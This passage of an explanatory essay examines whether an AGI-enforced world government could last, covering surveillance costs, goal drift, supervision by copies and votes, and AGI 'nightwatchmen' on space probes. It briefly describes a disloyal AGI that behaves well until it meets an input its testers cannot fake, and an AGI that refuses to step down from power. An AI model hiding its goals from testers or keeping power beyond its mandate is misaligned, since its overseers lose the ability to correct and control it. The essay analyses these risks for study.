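If necessary, the institution could assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost less than 1% of today's output. Finnveden and colleagues cite rates of progress from sixfold to 300-fold a decade, at which a thousandfold fall would take 12 to 39 years. They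 think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Natural disasters would be a smaller threat to machines than to people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that nature has about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If that risk never changed, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years. But machines can't catch diseases, and with nuclear power they could keep running through years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

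Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid. They can't rule out every possible source of change in AGIs' goals, so they are less sure that AGIs would keep the right ones. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up economic growth and new technology if these threatened its stability. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

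Aliens are the main exception, because they might already be stronger when they arrive. The supply of usable energy will also run out eventually. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues on similar grounds that no singleton can prevent every threat to its existence, though Bostrom's definition seems to require it to. That is a good objection to calling any singleton eternal, but it matters little to a forecast of even a billion years.

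### MacAskill on entrenchment

William MacAskill reaches similar conclusions in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, though he is more concerned with whether values last than with whether a particular regime does. He imagines a world power that has an AGI enforce a constitution. The original AGI could check later versions for changes in their goals, as if Americans could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret them.

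Most future minds will probably be artificial, and whoever designs them could make them approve of the government. Almost nobody would then want a different regime, so secession, rebellion and changing beliefs would be much less likely. The regime might not even need to spy on its subjects.

Leaders might start building such a system without planning to rule forever. AGI could pack centuries' worth of upheaval into a few decades, so a government that only wanted to last for its leaders' lifetimes might need institutions more stable than any in history. Once it had built them, making them last longer might take little extra effort.

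MacAskill says he is "not confident" that these developments will occur. He expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Some of that reduction could come from a world that stays divided, because AGI could also enforce treaties between rivals or entrench each country's government, so his estimate is not a one in three chance of a permanent singleton. AGI would therefore help a singleton last only if the singleton formed before its rivals used the same methods to make themselves permanent.

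### Mistakes, factions and surprises

A singleton could last even if its founders gave its AGIs the wrong goals. Suppose the founders wanted a world government that would step down after an emergency, and trained an AGI to hold power "until the world is safe". The AGI might decide that the world would never be safe enough, which would ruin the founders' plans but could make the singleton very durable. It might also step down far too early, which would end the singleton.

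An AGI's goals might also drift as it learned. People's values seem to be mixed up with everything else they know, and if the same is true of an AGI, new facts could change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose regularly resetting AGIs to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more, and settling hard questions by majority vote. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of making a bad decision, the majority would be wrong about 0.09% of the time.

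However, copies of one mind may make the same mistakes. An argument that corrupted one judge might corrupt all nine, and their vote would then not reveal the problem.

The institution could test its AGIs against such arguments, but it couldn't test everything. A disloyal AGI might behave perfectly until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem they couldn't solve. Close supervision in unfamiliar situations would reduce this risk. So would tools for reading an AGI's thoughts, though nobody knows how well they would work. As a last resort, the institution could ban troublesome ideas and stop all philosophical enquiry.

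The enforcers could also split into factions. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But each copy would inherit Stalin's ambition as well as his opinions, so every member of the Politburo would want to be the one in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* recognises this problem and prefers newly designed AGIs that care about the institution's goals instead of their own position. Even these might interpret the goals differently in different places. A single central interpreter would keep their interpretations consistent, but any fault in it would spread everywhere.

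Centralisation creates a similar weakness in computer security, which is Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant institution. A hack that would disable one country today might disable the whole world if everything ran on a single system. Backups would not help if every copy had the same flaw.

The safest way to prevent drift could leave a singleton less able to cope with surprises. If it banned new technology and new ideas, its AGIs would rarely face a question their founders had not considered, but they would also learn nothing that might help them in an unfamiliar crisis. With no neighbours to fear, a singleton would also lack the pressure to change that states face today, so it could stagnate for thousands of years without discovering that it had become fragile.

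None of these objections shows that a singleton would fail within any particular period. But together they make it hard to justify assuming in advance that the yearly risk would be as low as one in 9.5 million, because a single overlooked danger could push it far above that.

### Would a singleton choose to end?

A singleton might give up power even if nobody could take it away. MacAskill notes that a world dictator might later choose to do so, although he thinks most would try to entrench themselves. States have occasionally dissolved themselves. Czechoslovakia's parliament voted in 1992 to end the country, and two new states replaced it peacefully.

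A democratic singleton would be more likely to end this way than a dictatorship. Suppose its citizens voted every 25 years on whether to dissolve it, and each vote had a 1% chance of passing. The singleton would have a 67% chance of lasting a thousand years but less than a 2% chance of lasting ten thousand. Its founders could improve these odds by letting voters change anything except the singleton's existence. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to have an institution that can change only through approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. Such a singleton could survive even if its laws and leaders changed completely.

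If a singleton dissolved, the world would be divided again, at least until another one formed. Even a singleton that never chose to dissolve might last for only a small part of the future. A world government that lasted a million years, Assadi's example, would last more than three thousand times as long as Ciliberti's average empire, but it would rule for no more than a thousandth of the one to two billion years that complex life on Earth probably has left. The case for AGI-based stability is strongest for periods of millions of years, and a singleton would have to last far longer than that to shape most of the future.

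## Would settling space prevent or undo a single world order?

Because Bostrom's definition rules out any independent power within reach, settling space could keep a singleton from forming, or end one that already existed.

### How far can a government reach?

Nothing travels faster than light, so distance limits how soon a government can hear of a revolt, send orders and send help. This table's ship times within the solar system come from past missions and today's rockets.

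| Destination | Signal, one way | Ship, one way | What a government on Earth could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 days | Operate machines and question suspects remotely |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | About 7 months | Send orders every day, but not direct a fight |
| Neptune | About 4 hours | About 12 years | Answer a report the same day, but not send help in time |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 42 years at a tenth of light speed | Change a law and learn the result 8.5 years later |
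| Across the Milky Way | About 100,000 years | A million years at a tenth of light speed | Send standing instructions |

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, argues that no distant government could keep order by punishing offenders afterwards. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the galaxy's neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the punishment to someone else.

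Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia. In three months, light travels a quarter of a light-year, which is well beyond every planet in the solar system, but the nearest star is about 17 times that distance away. The comparison also understates the difficulty of interstellar government, because Britain could send soldiers as fast as letters, whereas soldiers in space would travel more slowly than messages sent at the speed of light.

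### Colonies around the Sun

An Earth government could probably communicate with the whole solar system, but it might struggle to send forces across it. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every 26 months. If a rebellion began just after one had passed, troops might not arrive for almost three years. While Mars still needed medicines or computer chips from Earth, the government could withhold them instead of sending troops. A colony that made everything it needed would be much harder to control. According to an essay in Nautilus, Earth will probably act as the solar system's capital while Mars, the dwarf planet Ceres and other settled bodies develop their own economies and politics.

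Deudney, who proposed the regime of vetoes over nuclear weapons, thinks such colonies would be dangerous. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he opposes large-scale space settlement, arguing that settlers would grow apart from Earth politically and eventually biologically, and that the ability to move asteroids could be used to bombard planets. He also warns that military control of the space around Earth could help one power dominate everyone on the planet. On his account, expansion into space could first help create a singleton and later create rivals to it.

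Close to Earth, attack looks easier than defence, because satellites follow predictable paths and can't hide. Salter (2026), in *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, notes that Russia scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments when it blew up one of its own satellites, and the space station's crew had to shelter in their capsules for two hours. Planets can't dodge attacks either, and an observer on Mars sees events on Earth with a delay of at most 22 minutes. Earth and Mars might therefore deter each other much as nuclear powers do now. That would leave the solar system multipolar, but conquest or a treaty could still unite it later.

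### Attack and defence between the stars

Settlements around other stars may be far enough away to stay independent permanently. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considered an extreme case, a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. Each side has three kinds of weapon: lasers, missiles that travel close to the speed of light, and invasion fleets.

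Lasers, missiles and invasion fleets each have a serious weakness. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, sees our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker therefore has to predict where its target will be five million years after the position it sees. That is possible for a star but not for a small habitat that changes course at random, so a cautious defender could spread its population across billions of habitats. Missiles can correct their aim on the way, but the defender only has to nudge them off course. Invasion fleets have to slow down, and their engines would reveal them.

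Missiles also arrive later than the light from their launch. If d is the distance, v the missile's speed and c the speed of light, the longest possible warning is

W = d/v − d/c

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review of an earlier version of this case, raises nine objections. One is that the laser would have to be far wider than the original argument assumed. Another is that defenders could not safely shelter behind a black hole, because its gravity would focus the beam. The review still concludes that the main claim may survive.

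A bigger problem for the singleton hypothesis is that the first interstellar rivals would be neighbours, whom distance protects much less. A laser's required width is roughly its wavelength times the distance to the target, divided by the size of the spot it must hit. The table assumes an infrared wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre.

| | Nearest star | Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | 8.5 years | 5 million years |
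| Width of laser needed to hit a 300 km spot | About 130 km | About 80 million km |
| Longest warning of a missile at 90% of light speed | Less than 6 months | About 280,000 years |
| Longest warning of a missile at 99% of light speed | About 16 days | About 25,000 years |

Moving habitats would still be hard to hit. One that changed its speed by a kilometre per second could be 270 million kilometres from its predicted position after 8.5 years. But a young colony with most of its people on one planet would be vulnerable. The warning times also assume that the defender sees the launch. The review gives a defender about 4,000 seconds to shoot at a missile first visible one light-hour away. Light from the missile would take 3,600 of those seconds to reach the target, so a defender without sensors farther out would have less than seven minutes to shoot.

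Distance may also remove the reasons for war. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other, presumably because they hardly interact. It mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have kept South America relatively peaceful in the same way. This is a reasonable answer to Deudney's fear of war, but independent star systems at peace would still have no single decision-maker.

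If defence does have the advantage over attack, whoever settles a star first may keep it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the original distribution of star systems could then last indefinitely, whether people had claimed them on arrival, bought them at auction or received them under some agreed scheme. If several powers first divided the universe among themselves, that division would tend to last.

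### The colonisation race

The people who settle first might also be those who care about little except settling. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists in which nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. The colonies choose their own strategies and their values vary. Each one grows for a while and then launches probes. If it launches N probes and one in A survives to found a new colony, its average number of successors is

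G = N / A

Suppose a colony could launch 3,000 probes and one in 1,000 would survive, so G, the average number of surviving probes per colony, is 3. If it launched earlier, when it could build only 1,000 probes, one would still survive on average to replace it, and its descendants would get ahead of colonies that waited. This competition pushes G down to 1 at the front of the wave, where almost all of the growth at each star goes into probes that never arrive.

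Small differences in patience can add up to a large lead. If stars are 10 light-years apart and probes travel at half the speed of light, each trip takes 20 years. Colonists who spend 80 years at each star advance 10 light-years a century, while those who spend 30 years advance 20. After 10,000 years the impatient group is 1,000 light-years ahead and has reached every new star first. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi adds that the speed of light makes such a lead valuable, because the first group through an area may keep its advantage for good.

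Hanson's model assumes that colonists are already independent, so it can't show that they will be. Hanson (2008) made this condition explicit in a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writing that the mix of colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". A singleton that existed before the first departure could set rules for the race to colonize or forbid it.

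The race also needs many generations of colonies for selection to work on, and there might be very few. According to *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, a summary of work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then copy itself and settle that galaxy's stars. *Space races*, a report by Sandberg, notes that this gives evolutionary pressure fewer chances to act than Hanson's short hops would. It also finds that if two groups from one species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Long-distance settlement would therefore favour a single sender, which could give every probe the same instructions.

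### A ruler on every ship

A singleton could avoid governing from a distance by sending its authority with the settlers. *Xenology*, an old book about extraterrestrial civilisations, suggests a version of this in which a galactic government places outposts and supply depots near its settlements in advance. Human garrisons might change sides over the centuries, but AGIs might keep the same goals for much longer.

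Delaney and Taylor propose in Forethought's essay that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in its colony by monitoring heavy industry and any new superintelligence. It would block every outgoing probe that did not carry a copy of the nightwatchman. The colonists could live as they liked, provided they respected property rights, did not create suffering on an astronomical scale and did nothing that might destroy the universe.

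The last rule exists because a good defence might not be enough. Some theories in physics allow "vacuum decay", in which a change in empty space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that a very advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately. If that is possible, one reckless colony could kill everyone in its path, leaving nobody to punish it.

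If attack is difficult, a colony can hold off an invasion from Earth, which counts against the hypothesis. Under this plan, however, the nightwatchman would arrive with the colony, and the same defensive advantage would help it keep other powers out.

The nightwatchmen would need to be extraordinarily reliable. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a nightwatchman with a one in a billion chance of ever failing, about 100 would fail. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, each nightwatchman's chance of failing could be no more than about one in ten trillion. A single failure might matter little if the neighbouring nightwatchmen could contain it, but it could be fatal if vacuum decay were possible.

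Identical nightwatchmen could also share a hidden fault and all fail together. Delaney and Taylor consider using several designs, but each extra design might have its own flaw. They would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

### One agency or many copies?

Even if every nightwatchman worked perfectly, they might be separate rulers with the same constitution. Agents with identical goals still need a way to make joint decisions. Delaney and Taylor suggest that everyone could vote on a change to the code, and every nightwatchman would then adopt the result.

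If the settled region extended 1,000 light-years in every direction from the capital, the vote would take 3,000 years, because the proposal, the returning votes and the result would each take 1,000 years to travel between the capital and the edge. Across the whole Milky Way, it would take about 150,000 years. The vote would still end in one decision that bound everybody, so it seems to meet Bostrom's requirement of a single agency. But the nightwatchmen would have to handle every emergency under existing rules.

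A code that nobody could update is harder to classify. Like Bostrom's universal moral code, it could coordinate the whole society, but only on problems its designers had foreseen, such as a wasteful race for stars. The nightwatchmen could not agree on a joint response to a new problem, so they would be a singleton only in a weak sense.

The expansion of the universe will eventually prevent messages from travelling between distant galaxies. On Bostrom's definition, each isolated region would then be a separate world, even if they all had the same nightwatchman. Delaney and Taylor suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point, since a disaster in one region could no longer spread to the others. They think most lives might be lived in this later period, so a singleton could control the whole settlement of space and still be absent for most of history.

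### Which comes first?

Whether settling space would prevent a singleton depends more on whether one forms before settlers leave than on how far they travel. If a singleton forms first, it can choose the settlers and put an enforcer on every ship. If independent groups leave first, uniting them becomes harder by every route. Conquest would have to overcome any advantage the defenders had. Negotiating a treaty with settlers at even the nearest star would take 8.5 years per exchange of proposals, so ten rounds would take 85 years. Colonies that never met would also have little pressure to keep the same values.

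Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill calculates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all reachable galaxies beyond it. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base, along with a radio telescope to receive further instructions. But one minute of the Sun's output is more energy than the world would use in 35 million years at today's rate, so settlement on this scale would have to wait for an enormous expansion of industry in space, though a few early probes would need far less energy.

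Colonists might also have reason to wait. In several versions of Hanson's model, the most successful colonists launch only after growth at home has slowed, because a colony that is still growing quickly will soon be able to send many more probes. If the first settlers reasoned this way, the world would have more time to unify, though an impatient group could still leave early.

For now, everyone who goes to space has to leave from Earth, so control of rocket launches could decide who settles space. The United States might have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is in service, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, examined two ways a country could use such a lead. It could occupy the best orbits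 and lunar sites, but this would make a rival's $1 trillion space programme only about 5–7% more expensive. It could instead place interceptors in orbit to shoot down other countries' rockets during takeoff. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system able to attempt this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years.

The estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, and rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on American launch sites. Forethought's summary of the paper gives about an 85% chance that growth in space will create a big lead for the first mover that others can still recover from, and about a 5% chance that it will produce a decisive strategic advantage. Growth in space may therefore do little to create a singleton. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that fast enough growth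 would give one actor a decisive advantage on Earth before it needed to expand into space.

Governments have begun to compete for position in space anyway. Salter reports that the United States confirmed in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit. In November, Donald Trump asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law (Dinner 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). Other countries need not accept that claim, and neither step gives the United States authority over them.

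Settling the solar system before the Earth united would add rivals but leave time to bring them under one authority. The first independent launch to another star would be much harder to undo. Suppose a probe leaves for the nearest star at 90% of light speed, and the Earth unites ten years later and immediately sends a nightwatchman after it at 99%. The nightwatchman would arrive more than nine years after the probe, which might have had time to build defences and launch probes of its own.
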